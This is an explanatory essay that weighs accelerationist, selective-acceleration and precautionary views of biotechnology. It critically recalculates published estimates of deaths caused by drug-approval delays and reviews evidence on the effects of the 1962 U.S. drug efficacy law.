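# Accelerating Biotechnology: Deaths from Delay, Selective Acceleration and the Case for Precaution

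## What do accelerationists, selective accelerationists and advocates of precaution claim?

Biotechnology is the use of living things, or of molecules and processes taken from them, to make something useful. It includes vaccines, drugs made in engineered cells, gene therapy, genetically modified crops and the techniques used in fertility clinics. It also includes methods for altering viruses and bacteria, which help vaccine makers but could also help someone start an epidemic. Ordinary chemical drugs fall outside the strict definition, but the dispute over speed covers them too, because they go through the same regulators and supply much of the evidence about delay.

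About 150,000 people die each day, and *The costs of caution*, an essay about slowing AI, notes that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. A *delay death* is a death that would not have happened when it did if an effective technology had been available earlier. Accelerationists regard delay as the main danger and want technology to develop much faster. Advocates of precaution put the burden on whoever introduces a hazard. Selective accelerationists would speed up the technologies they expect to save lives or reduce risk, slow or guard the ones they expect to do grave harm, and check the outcomes.

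### Full acceleration, and where the word came from

The bluntest statement of the accelerationist case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources run out. He also argues that medicine today is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together. He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

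Andreessen's murder charge is about AI, and it bears on biotechnology because AI might find cures. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. On the first question, *The costs of caution* shows that some people do accept slower medical progress in order to slow AI. The second is harder for Andreessen, since he counts only the deaths that AI could prevent.

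Andreessen inherited the word "accelerationism" from political theory, where it began as a criticism. Benjamin Noys coined it for thinkers he opposed, and he looks back on the term in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025). Those thinkers' favourite text was a 1972 passage in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path lay in pushing the market further instead of withdrawing from it. The English philosopher Nick Land went furthest in this direction. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) contrasts a thermostat, which keeps a room at one temperature by correcting every drift, with a runaway circuit that feeds on its own output. Land sees capitalism as a runaway circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and the whole grows only for the sake of growth, with mankind as its "temporary host".

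Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wanted to develop technology without capitalism. Their 2013 *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but within fixed limits, and that it produces patent wars and slightly better gadgets when it might have produced space travel and less work. They proposed to keep its infrastructure and use it for common ends under a planned economy, and they warned that technology would never be enough without political action. Land replied that any separation of capitalism from technological acceleration would be artificial.

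Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was launched online in May 2022 by a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that July. *Notes* starts from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and markets are increasingly effective ways of doing so. Speeding these up therefore follows the "will of the universe". A second, more practical argument is that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, and their rules suppress the variety that lets the system adapt, so competition will find the uses of a new technology better than regulators can.

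The physics gives this little support, because a tendency in nature does not make its result good. One reader illustrated this in a comment on the post, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The argument about regulators doesn't depend on the physics, and it is the one that is relevant to medicine. So far e/acc has focused more on computers than on drugs. An adherent writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* admitted that the movement was mostly about AI for now, but considered biotechnology part of its scope.

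From Land the newer accelerationists keep the picture of markets and technology driving each other upward, and the distrust of anyone who tries to steer. The e/acc notes credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen borrows his phrase "techno-capital machine" and includes him in a list of patron saints. The founders of e/acc also share some of Land's detachment from the human species, since they profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen does not follow them there: his machine works for people, and he defines accelerationism as the deliberate propulsion of technology, where Land described a process that nobody directs. The planning and the hope of leaving capitalism behind have gone altogether. Noys, still a critic, regards e/acc as a corporate revival of the right-wing strand. (He also records a use of the word among violent far-right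 groups who hope to hasten social conflict, which has no connection with biology or medicine.)

For biotechnology, the important change from Land to Andreessen is in the justification for acceleration. Land would not have seen deaths from delay as a reason to accelerate, because the process he describes has no purpose that deaths could frustrate. Andreessen says that speed is good because it saves lives, which can be checked by counting lives.

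### Selective acceleration

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of what accelerationists say. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) holds that technology and growth have on balance been massively good for humanity, and that the harm from delay is "hard to overstate". He adds that restraint is unstable unless some authority can enforce it everywhere, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked for nuclear weapons so far, but does not expect such strategies to work forever. He disagrees with e/acc about what to accelerate. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, accelerating everything leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a protector who takes power and keeps it, so he would favour defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. A related, older idea is differential technological development,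 the proposal to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Michael Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Selective acceleration depends on someone being able to tell, before a technology exists, whether it should be accelerated. Full accelerationists doubt that anyone can do this, and advocates of precaution doubt that the people building the technology will do it honestly.

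### Precaution

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 people, including scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists, at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The meeting produced a well-known wording of the precautionary principle, which SEHN published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It states that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. It also calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action". The organisers objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what injured them.

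The signatories had toxic chemicals and environmental damage in mind. Medicine already worked largely as they wished, since a company that wants to sell a new drug has to produce the evidence for it. Drug regulation matters so much to the wider dispute partly because it shows what happens when the burden of proof falls on the proponent.

Other cautious thinkers put less weight on the burden of proof and more on the size of the worst outcome. They worry about *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation's prospects. In biology the obvious candidate is an engineered pandemic. *The costs of caution* applies the same reasoning to AI. Its author has grandparents in their nineties and thinks that advanced AI may be their best chance of living more than a few years longer, but still wants to go slowly because a catastrophe could not be undone.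 One reader, who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, agreed. Some advocates of caution have therefore considered the people who die waiting and still judge the existential risk to be greater.

### How a drug reaches patients

A drug starts in the laboratory. According to a factsheet from the Florida Department of Health, researchers choose a disease and a compound, then use animals of several species to learn how a body absorbs and breaks down the compound. Before testing the compound in people, an American developer applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to review the plan. Three phases of trials in people follow. The figures below are from *Step 3*, a page of the FDA's guide to drug development.

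| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | About 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, these shares mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all the trials. The trials take between two and six and a half years, not counting the gaps between them. The developer then submits all the animal and human data to the FDA for review. If the FDA approves the drug, monitoring continues in several thousand patients.

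Reformers can shorten this sequence at different points. In September 2026 the FDA began a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In practice, the FDA has already loosened its demand for evidence at the approval stage. It still tells developers in its guide that they need adequate data from two large controlled trials, but Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 approvals have most often rested on a single study.

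Trials also go faster when they measure something that changes early. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage or cholesterol level, that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. A tumour may shrink within months, while a difference in survival can take years to appear. But a treatment can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack was a plausible surrogate for preventing sudden death. In the late 1980s an American trial tested drugs that did this, and the patients who took them died more often than those on placebo.

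Researchers often count *life-years* as well as deaths. One life-year is one year of life for one person. A vaccine that saves a five-year-old who then lives to 75 adds 70 life-years, while a drug that gives an 80-year-old man six more months adds half a life-year. Both count as one death postponed, so the choice of unit can change which delays look worst.

### Why a regulator fears one error more than the other

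A regulator can make two kinds of error. *False approval* (a Type I error) means accepting a product that does not work or does harm. *False rejection* (a Type II error) means refusing or delaying one that works. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. Suppose a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing a trial and a good drug has a nine in ten chance. If the regulator requires success in two independent trials, the useless drug's chance of passing both falls to one in 1,600. But the good drug's chance of failing rises from 10 to 19 per cent, and the decision may take longer. Larger trials would reduce both errors, but they cost more and usually take longer.

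The two errors also differ in whether their victims can be identified. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries around 1960, caused severe limb malformations in thousands of children, whose parents could see the harm and soon learned its cause. The victims of delay are harder to identify. Suppose a disease kills 10 per cent of patients and a new drug would cut this to 8 per cent. If 100,000 people fall ill during a year in which the regulator is still deliberating, 10,000 die instead of 8,000. The delay causes 2,000 deaths, but nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved, and their families correctly attribute the deaths to the disease.

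An official who approves a harmful drug may therefore face journalists, lawsuits and a legislative hearing at which the injured can testify, while one who asks for another trial faces an annoyed company and gets a better-documented file. This gives even a conscientious official a reason to demand more evidence than the total number of lives at stake would justify.

It is less clear how strong this bias is in practice. Delay is safer for officials because its victims are hard to identify, but the victims of a mistaken approval are sometimes hard to identify too. The painkiller Vioxx raised the rate of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and stayed on sale for about five years. People waiting for a drug are also sometimes very visible. In 1988, AIDS patients who expected to be victims of delay themselves demonstrated outside the FDA. Companies push for approval as well, and the trend that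 Kaplan found is hard to reconcile with an agency that only grows more cautious. The incentive is a good reason to suspect too much delay, but it cannot show how much there is.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

These camps disagree partly about facts, such as how many people die because treatments arrive late, how likely a biological catastrophe is, and whether faster research makes one more or less likely. Buterin's claim that restraint breaks down when somebody cheats is also empirical, though it is hard to test in advance.

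Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose that speeding up a line of research by a year would save a million lives but add a small chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the gamble breaks even when the added chance is one in 8,000. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born would refuse it at a far smaller added chance. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay about AI, bases the case for speed on the billions of people alive today, who would get faster medical progress and greater prosperity. The essay adds that outside debates about AI, almost nobody demands an account of the next billion years, because people accept that such distant effects are extremely hard to predict. This reply is partly factual, since a person could care about future generations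 as much as about the living and still think that nobody knows how to help them.

The remaining moral question is whether failing to save someone is as bad as harming them. Andreessen assumes that it is, or nearly, when he uses the word "murder". People who think harming is worse may want several lives saved for each one taken, and they will see the regulator's greater fear of false approval as partly justified. A regulator who forbids a drug to a willing patient is a harder case for them, because he is stopping someone else who was ready to try to save the patient.

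## How are deaths from delay counted?

*Deadly Overcaution*, an essay published around 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, contains the question behind every count of delay deaths: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?" The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in The Dispatch's *Extending Years of Life Through Innovations in Drug Therapy* (2024), says that these people lie in an *invisible graveyard*.

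To estimate the size of the graveyard, multiply four numbers:

*delay deaths = years of delay × patients eligible each year × share who would have been treated × absolute fall in their risk of dying*

The calculation uses the absolute fall in the death rate, which can be much smaller than the relative fall. By CEI's figures, streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, cut deaths in hospital after a heart attack by 18 per cent. Only 9 per cent of these patients were dying in hospital, so the absolute fall was 18 per cent of 9 per cent, or 1.6 percentage points. About 700,000 Americans a year went into hospital with a heart attack. If all of them had received streptokinase, about 11,000 more would have lived each year. The FDA took two years to review the application, so CEI puts the loss at 22,000 lives.

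That calculation counts every heart-attack patient as treated, but many reach hospital too late for a clot-dissolving drug or have too high a risk of bleeding. If a quarter of all heart-attack patients had received the drug, the estimate would be about 5,500 deaths.

### Corrections to the simple sum

The length of the delay depends on when counting starts. CEI counts only the FDA's review, which begins once the company has finished its trials and applied, because the agency is plainly responsible for that wait. Other writers count from a drug's approval in another country. Both methods would find much less delay now than in 1990. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that a review took more than 29 months on average in 1992, against a median of 12 months today, or eight for priority drugs. It also reports that about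 70 per cent of new medicines are now approved in the United States first. The very large modern totals come from starting the count much earlier and treating the trials themselves as delay.

Doctors also take up new drugs slowly. CEI replies that any level of use a drug reaches a year from now would have come sooner without the review. This is mostly right. Suppose 10 per cent of eligible patients get a drug in its first year on sale, 30 per cent in its second and 50 per cent in every year after that. If the drug had been approved a year earlier, doctors would have treated an extra 10 per cent of patients in the first year, 20 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, which adds up to 50 per cent of one year's patients. Slow uptake therefore spreads the loss over several years without shrinking it, and the formula should use the share of patients the drug eventually reaches. The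 argument fails if doctors read the foreign trials while they wait and adopt the drug faster once it arrives, or if a better treatment replaces it before its use levels off.

The reduction in risk has to be measured against whatever patients were already getting. CEI also complains of a delay in approving TPA, a genetically engineered clot-dissolver that eight other countries had approved by late 1987. But the FDA approved TPA shortly after streptokinase, and a CEI footnote mentions a 1990 study in which the older drug worked as well. For a patient who could get streptokinase, waiting for TPA may have done no harm. Adding together the deaths from the two delays would also count many people twice, since both drugs would have saved many of the same people.

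Side effects also have to be subtracted from the total. If a trial counts deaths from every cause, its result already accounts for fatal side effects, but many trials don't count deaths. Misoprostol, which the FDA approved in 1988, prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. CEI starts from the 10,000 to 20,000 Americans killed by these ulcers each year, assumes the drug is 94 per cent effective, and estimates that a review of nine and a half months caused 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. But the 94 per cent referred to ulcers, most of which are not fatal. A trial of nearly 9,000 arthritis patients, reported in 1995, found that misoprostol cut serious complications by about 40 per cent. Using that figure reduces CEI's estimate to between 3,000 and 6,000 deaths, even if every patient had taken the drug. Evidence on such outcomes is often missing when a drug is approved.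 Econlib points out that beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins get much of the credit for the fall in deaths from heart disease, yet very few of them were approved on the basis of trials that measured illness or death.

A count of deaths also depends on how long researchers follow patients. A drug may cut the risk of death from 16 to 10 per cent over two years, but over a century the risk is 100 per cent with or without it. A count of life-years is safer because the drug changes when people die. If a cancer drug extends the lives of 10,000 patients a year by four months each, a year's delay loses about 3,300 life-years but may be counted as 10,000 deaths.

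The hardest correction is for drugs that would have failed. Everyone who counts deaths from delay picks drugs that turned out to work, but regulators can't know in advance which ones will. By the FDA's figures, only eight to ten of every hundred drugs that finish Phase 1 get through the remaining trials. Releasing every drug after Phase 1 would give patients the drugs that work earlier, but also about ten times as many that don't work or do harm, and some patients would take those instead of something better. This problem affects CEI's method less than most, because the trials have already removed most of the failures by the time a company applies for approval.

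CEI wanted the government to publish such a count with every major approval. Frank Young, then the FDA's commissioner, agreed in 1989 that this was feasible but thought others should do it.

### Beta-blockers

Critics of the FDA most often cite the example of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart by blocking the effect of adrenaline. Doctors first used them for angina and high blood pressure, and later to prevent deaths in people who had survived a heart attack. The FDA held up most of them for years. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, defended the delay in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) in 1978, saying that the agency had required long animal studies because some beta-blockers were suspected of causing tumours and patients would be taking them for life. William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, replied in the same journal that one of them, practolol, "could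 now be saving 10,000 lives each year" in the United States.

In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, the first beta-blocker for heart-attack survivors. In *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, Williams (2018), an economist and newspaper columnist, recalls the agency "boasting" that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and concludes that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, estimates about 30,000 deaths from a three-year gap between British and American approval. Neither shows his calculation, but the totals are easy to reconstruct.

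| Length of delay | Lives saved per year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, the gap that Pandolfi gives | 10,000 (Wardell's figure) | 30,000 |
| About 6 years, from the mid-1970s to 1981 | 17,000 (the FDA's upper figure) | 100,000 |
| About 6 years | 8,500 (if half as many patients took it) | 50,000 |
| 7 months, from the timolol trial to approval | 17,000 | 10,000 |

CEI describes a ten-year delay, from 1967 to 1976, which at Wardell's rate of 10,000 lives a year would also make 100,000. But nobody in 1967 had good evidence that a beta-blocker prevented deaths after a heart attack. That evidence came from trials in the mid-1970s. The best known of them tested practolol, the drug on which Wardell's estimate depended. At about the same time, its British maker withdrew it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Wardell knew about these side effects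 and thought doctors could make them trivial compared with the lives saved.

The evidence for timolol was a Norwegian trial of 1,884 heart-attack survivors, published in April 1981. Of 939 patients on placebo, 152 died, against 98 of 945 on timolol, an absolute fall of 5.8 percentage points. To save 17,000 people a year at that rate, doctors would have had to treat about 290,000, or nearly half of the Americans who left hospital alive after a heart attack (by CEI's figures for the late 1980s). A larger American trial of another beta-blocker, propranolol, ended ahead of schedule that October because the benefit was clear. Deaths fell from 9.8 to 7.2 per cent, and at that rate doctors would have had to treat nearly all such patients to save 17,000. The figure of 17,000 was therefore an upper limit, as the FDA's "up to" implied, and Williams multiplied it by six.

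American doctors convinced by the trials of the 1970s could have given propranolol to heart-attack survivors without waiting for the FDA, because it had been on sale in the United States since the late 1960s for other conditions and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. Approval would still have brought the treatment to many more patients, since companies may advertise only approved uses. Wardell also charged that the FDA's demands had kept American heart researchers working for about seven years on questions that had already been answered. If he was right, the trials themselves came late. Even so, 100,000 deaths looks too high, and a figure in the low tens of thousands is much easier to defend.

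### The 102 million

Some estimates are a thousand times larger. Mike P. Sinn's *The Continuous Evidence Generation Protocol* estimates that testing delays have caused 102 million deaths since 1962, when American law began to require proof that a drug works. The estimate ranges from 37 million to 214 million. Sinn writes for the Institute for Accelerated Medicine, and his estimate is part of a campaign to move 1 per cent of military spending into medicine. The campaign also has a satirical manual, Wishonia's *How to End War and Disease*.

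Sinn measures delay from the end of Phase 1 to approval, a period he calls the "efficacy lag", which averages 8.2 years. If every drug had arrived 8.2 years sooner, the additional lives saved would be roughly 8.2 times the number those drugs now save each year. For the total to be 102 million, drugs approved since 1962 must be saving about 12 million people a year worldwide, or more than one for every five who die. That may not be absurd, but the calculation also assumes that poor countries would have received each drug 8.2 years sooner. Patients there often wait long after American trials have ended because of price or a shortage of clinics.

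The 102 million figure covers only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Sinn therefore assumes that doctors would know, at the end of Phase 1, which drugs the later trials would show to work. At that stage perhaps a hundred people have taken the drug, many of them healthy volunteers. Sinn replies in a companion paper, *Ubiquitous Pragmatic Trial Impact Analysis*, that doctors did find out for themselves before 1962. He says that some 144,000 American physicians tried drugs on their patients, that *JAMA* compiled their reports, and that this was how medicine identified antibiotics and vaccines.

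Doctors can learn a lot this way when a drug has a dramatic effect, as penicillin did. Smaller effects are much harder to see. If a drug cuts deaths from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, a doctor with a hundred such patients a year can expect eight deaths instead of ten, but chance alone often changes the number by three. The medical researcher Jerry Avorn recalls in UChicago News' *Are Your Medications Safe and Effective* that before 1962 a company could also sell a drug without showing that it worked. The fact that a drug stayed on the market was therefore little evidence that it worked. Sinn's own list of safety failures includes hormone replacement therapy, which doctors prescribed for decades before a large trial revealed the risks.

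Seliger (2024), a writer who was dying of cancer and wanted access to experimental drugs, offered surgery as a counterexample because it works well without an equivalent of the FDA. Transplants alone saved 2.3 million life-years over 25 years. But a liver transplant is more like penicillin than timolol, because the patient soon dies without one. Surgeons did misjudge operations whose benefit was less obvious. In the 1950s they tied off arteries in the chest to treat angina, and stopped after small trials in which patients who had only a skin incision did just as well.

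Sinn wants patients to get drugs after Phase 1 by joining large, cheap trials inside ordinary medical care. He admires RECOVERY, the British trial that found an effective COVID-19 treatment within a hundred days, and concedes that randomised trials are needed to establish cause. RECOVERY is a good argument for faster trials, but it was itself a test of efficacy, and it found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not help. A fair estimate would count the lives that quicker testing could save and subtract the harm to people who meanwhile took drugs that turned out to fail, which would give a figure far smaller than 102 million.

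### The $10 trillion

In June 2026 the economist Tomas Philipson wrote in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* that cutting a year from the approval process would generate about $10 trillion in economic value (Philipson, 2026). Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group, published the underlying report, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. Philipson is the group's senior fellow and was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in Donald Trump's first term. In November 2025, he had already urged Congress in a letter to relax or repeal the requirement to prove efficacy (Philipson, 2025). His background and earlier position are reasons to check how he calculated the figure, though they don't make it wrong.

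Philipson starts from what people would pay for medical products, so lives saved count only as part of that amount. If you would pay $100 a year to be able to brush your teeth and a toothbrush costs $5, he explains, being able to brush your teeth is worth 20 times the price. For medical products he puts this multiple at around 15. Americans spent about $676 billion on them in 2024, and 15 times that is $10.1 trillion. In *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead count life-years directly. They estimate that ending cancer deaths in the United States for 35 years from 2030 would save 380 million life-years, and they price these with the values that the federal government uses to judge its own regulations.

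Federal agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so the $10 trillion equals a million lives, about a third of all deaths in the United States in a year. That is a believable value for having every drug and medical device for one year, compared with having none, but a much less believable estimate of the gain from a reform. The products that Americans bought in 2024 are already on sale, so a reform cannot get them approved earlier. It would speed up only new products, whose share of the market grows over decades, and many of them will replace something nearly as good. The calculation also does not account for products that reach patients sooner because the FDA asked for less evidence, and then turn out not to work.

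Philipson's range for speeding up products by one to six years is $10 trillion to $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026) reports a wider range, $4 trillion to $61 trillion, for consumers and producers together. Producers gain from speed. Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026) describes research by David Ridley in which reaching the market four months early could earn a company hundreds of millions of dollars in extra profit. But patients and insurers pay part of that profit, and it is a poor measure of how many people live longer.

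Philipson recommends reforms including wider use of trials without a conventional control group, more use of AI in reviews, and stronger "right to try" rules for patients who want unapproved drugs. He may be right about some of them, but his $10 trillion figure is the value of saving a year and isn't evidence that these reforms would save one. The publisher, Unleash Prosperity, has been less careful. *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) credits the study with showing that faster approval could save "hundreds of millions of years of life" and with helping to bring about a new FDA policy three weeks after the study appeared.

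### One late drug, or late progress

The death counts for beta-blockers and streptokinase each depend on a delay to a single drug. The rest of medicine could have advanced at its usual speed, and the death toll from the delay stopped growing once the drug was in general use. Other claims depend on every future treatment arriving late.

Philipson's $10 trillion is one of these, since it covers the combined value of all medical products. Sinn makes the assumption explicitly in a separate estimate of 416 million future deaths. He multiplies 8.2 years by 338 days a year and 150,000 deaths a day. He uses 338 days because it is 92.6 per cent of 365, and he expects medicine eventually to be able to prevent that share of deaths. He counts deaths in the 8.2 years before each cure arrives, whenever that is, so many of the people included have not been born. The estimate assumes that almost every cause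 of death will eventually have a cure and that every cure will be delayed by the same 8.2 years.

Sinn then supposes that much larger trial capacity would bring treatments forward by an average of 212 years, saving 10.7 billion lives. Most of those years come from a backlog of 6,650 rare diseases without a treatment, which would take 443 years to clear at the present rate of 15 a year. He applies the resulting shift to deaths from all diseases, but most people die of common illnesses such as heart disease and cancer, which already have treatments and so are not in the backlog.

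Other claims concern drugs that were never developed. In an article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the 1962 law led to deaths because companies developed fewer good drugs. This loss could be larger than the loss from any delay, because a missing drug saves nobody until someone else invents it, and its absence may also hold back later drugs that would have built on it. The formula cannot measure this loss, because a missing drug has no trial to show how much it reduces risk and no approval date to mark the end of the delay. An estimate has to compare the number of drugs companies developed with the number they would have developed under a different law.

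## Has stricter drug regulation cost more lives than it saved?

Congress passed the law that critics blame for these missing drugs in October 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A West German company had begun selling the sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. A 1938 law required the company to show only that the drug was safe, and approval was automatic if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still asking for data when the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. By then the American company had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States.

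Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959, but his bill made little progress until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then unanimously passed a version of the bill. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list four changes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Before testing a drug in people, they had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and automatic approval ended.

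Thalidomide would have passed an efficacy test, because it was a good sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old safety rule. The new control over experiments would have helped, since it covered the tablets that the company handed out. But if requiring proof of efficacy has saved lives, it has mostly done so by stopping people from taking useless drugs instead of better ones, and those lives are as hard to identify as the ones lost to delay.

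### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first thorough cost-benefit study of the law in 1973. He counted *new chemical entities*, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before, and left out new mixtures and new doses of old drugs. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the market, which he measured by prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then projected that relationship forward to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law.

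The projection was 41 new drugs a year, and the actual number was 16. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, calls this sharp and lasting fall Peltzman's most memorable finding. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove efficacy, and found that the number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by 54 per cent relative to Britain.

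The law was supposed to reduce the number of new drugs by keeping out the ones that didn't work. Peltzman therefore looked for evidence that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, and should have held up better once the FDA was checking, but they held up no better. He also used ratings from hospitals, from panels advising state welfare agencies and from the American Medical Association. By these ratings, fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective, both before and after the law. The association's ratings showed more ineffective drugs before 1963, but such drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards.

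Peltzman then valued the loss in money by estimating how much more the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers than they would have cost, and subtracting what buyers saved by not wasting money on useless ones. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, puts the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year. It adds that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and, by reducing competition, raised prices by $50 million a year. According to an earlier summary in Reason, Peltzman also weighed the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing.

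*Spotlight* describes the $300 million to $400 million as a cost in sickness and death, but Peltzman derived it from what people paid for drugs, so it counts new sleeping pills as well as new heart drugs. In today's money the loss is a few billion dollars a year, equivalent to a few hundred lives at the $10 million federal agencies assign to each. The loss of life could be larger, because people may have paid far less for some drugs than they would have if they had known how well those drugs worked. Still, anyone who cites Peltzman for a death toll in the hundreds of thousands is relying on a figure he did not calculate.

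### Did the law cause the fall?

Peltzman's model doesn't account for supply. If companies were running out of easy discoveries in the 1960s, its estimate of the law's effect would include the resulting fall in new drugs. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, believed they were running out, and pointed out that new drugs had also declined in England, France and Germany. Others thought better methods for detecting toxic effects had made testing more expensive, and that companies would have used those methods even without the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so much that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

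Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a control. British companies had access to the same science, and British doctors had seen far more of thalidomide's effects than American doctors had. But Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, the researchers counted the new drugs its industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of its research spending about five years earlier.

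| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except American regulation, then that regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. In a fuller statistical analysis, stricter regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by a similar factor, between 1.8 and 2.3, over the decade after the law. The researchers also found that the FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. After 1970, when Britain also required proof, British productivity fell faster than American productivity.

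The comparison has weaknesses. The British figures cover only two years before the law, and British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to meet American rules. The second problem would make the estimate of the law's effect too low, because the FDA would then have caused some of the British decline too. On this evidence, the law had a large effect, as Peltzman argued, but he was wrong to blame it for the whole decline, since new drugs were becoming harder to find everywhere. A law that doubles the cost of a new drug roughly halves the number that a given research budget can produce, which is close to the 54 per cent fall he found relative to Britain.

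### Were the missing drugs worth having?

Schmidt also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, which would mean the law had mostly removed unimportant ones. Grabowski and colleagues reply that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline, as does at least one earlier FDA list. Sales also suggest a decline. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20 per cent of American prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 accounted for 5.5 per cent.

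Sales and doctors' ratings are poor evidence that a drug works, though, because before 1962 many doctors had no good trial to consult. The law also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 3,400 of these products and found about 1,050 ineffective, nearly a third. Peltzman's ratings had suggested fewer than a tenth, partly because he did not count mixtures of older drugs, which made up many of the rejected products. But doctors had prescribed the rejected products for years without noticing that they didn't work, so his finding that new drugs kept their sales does not show that those drugs worked.

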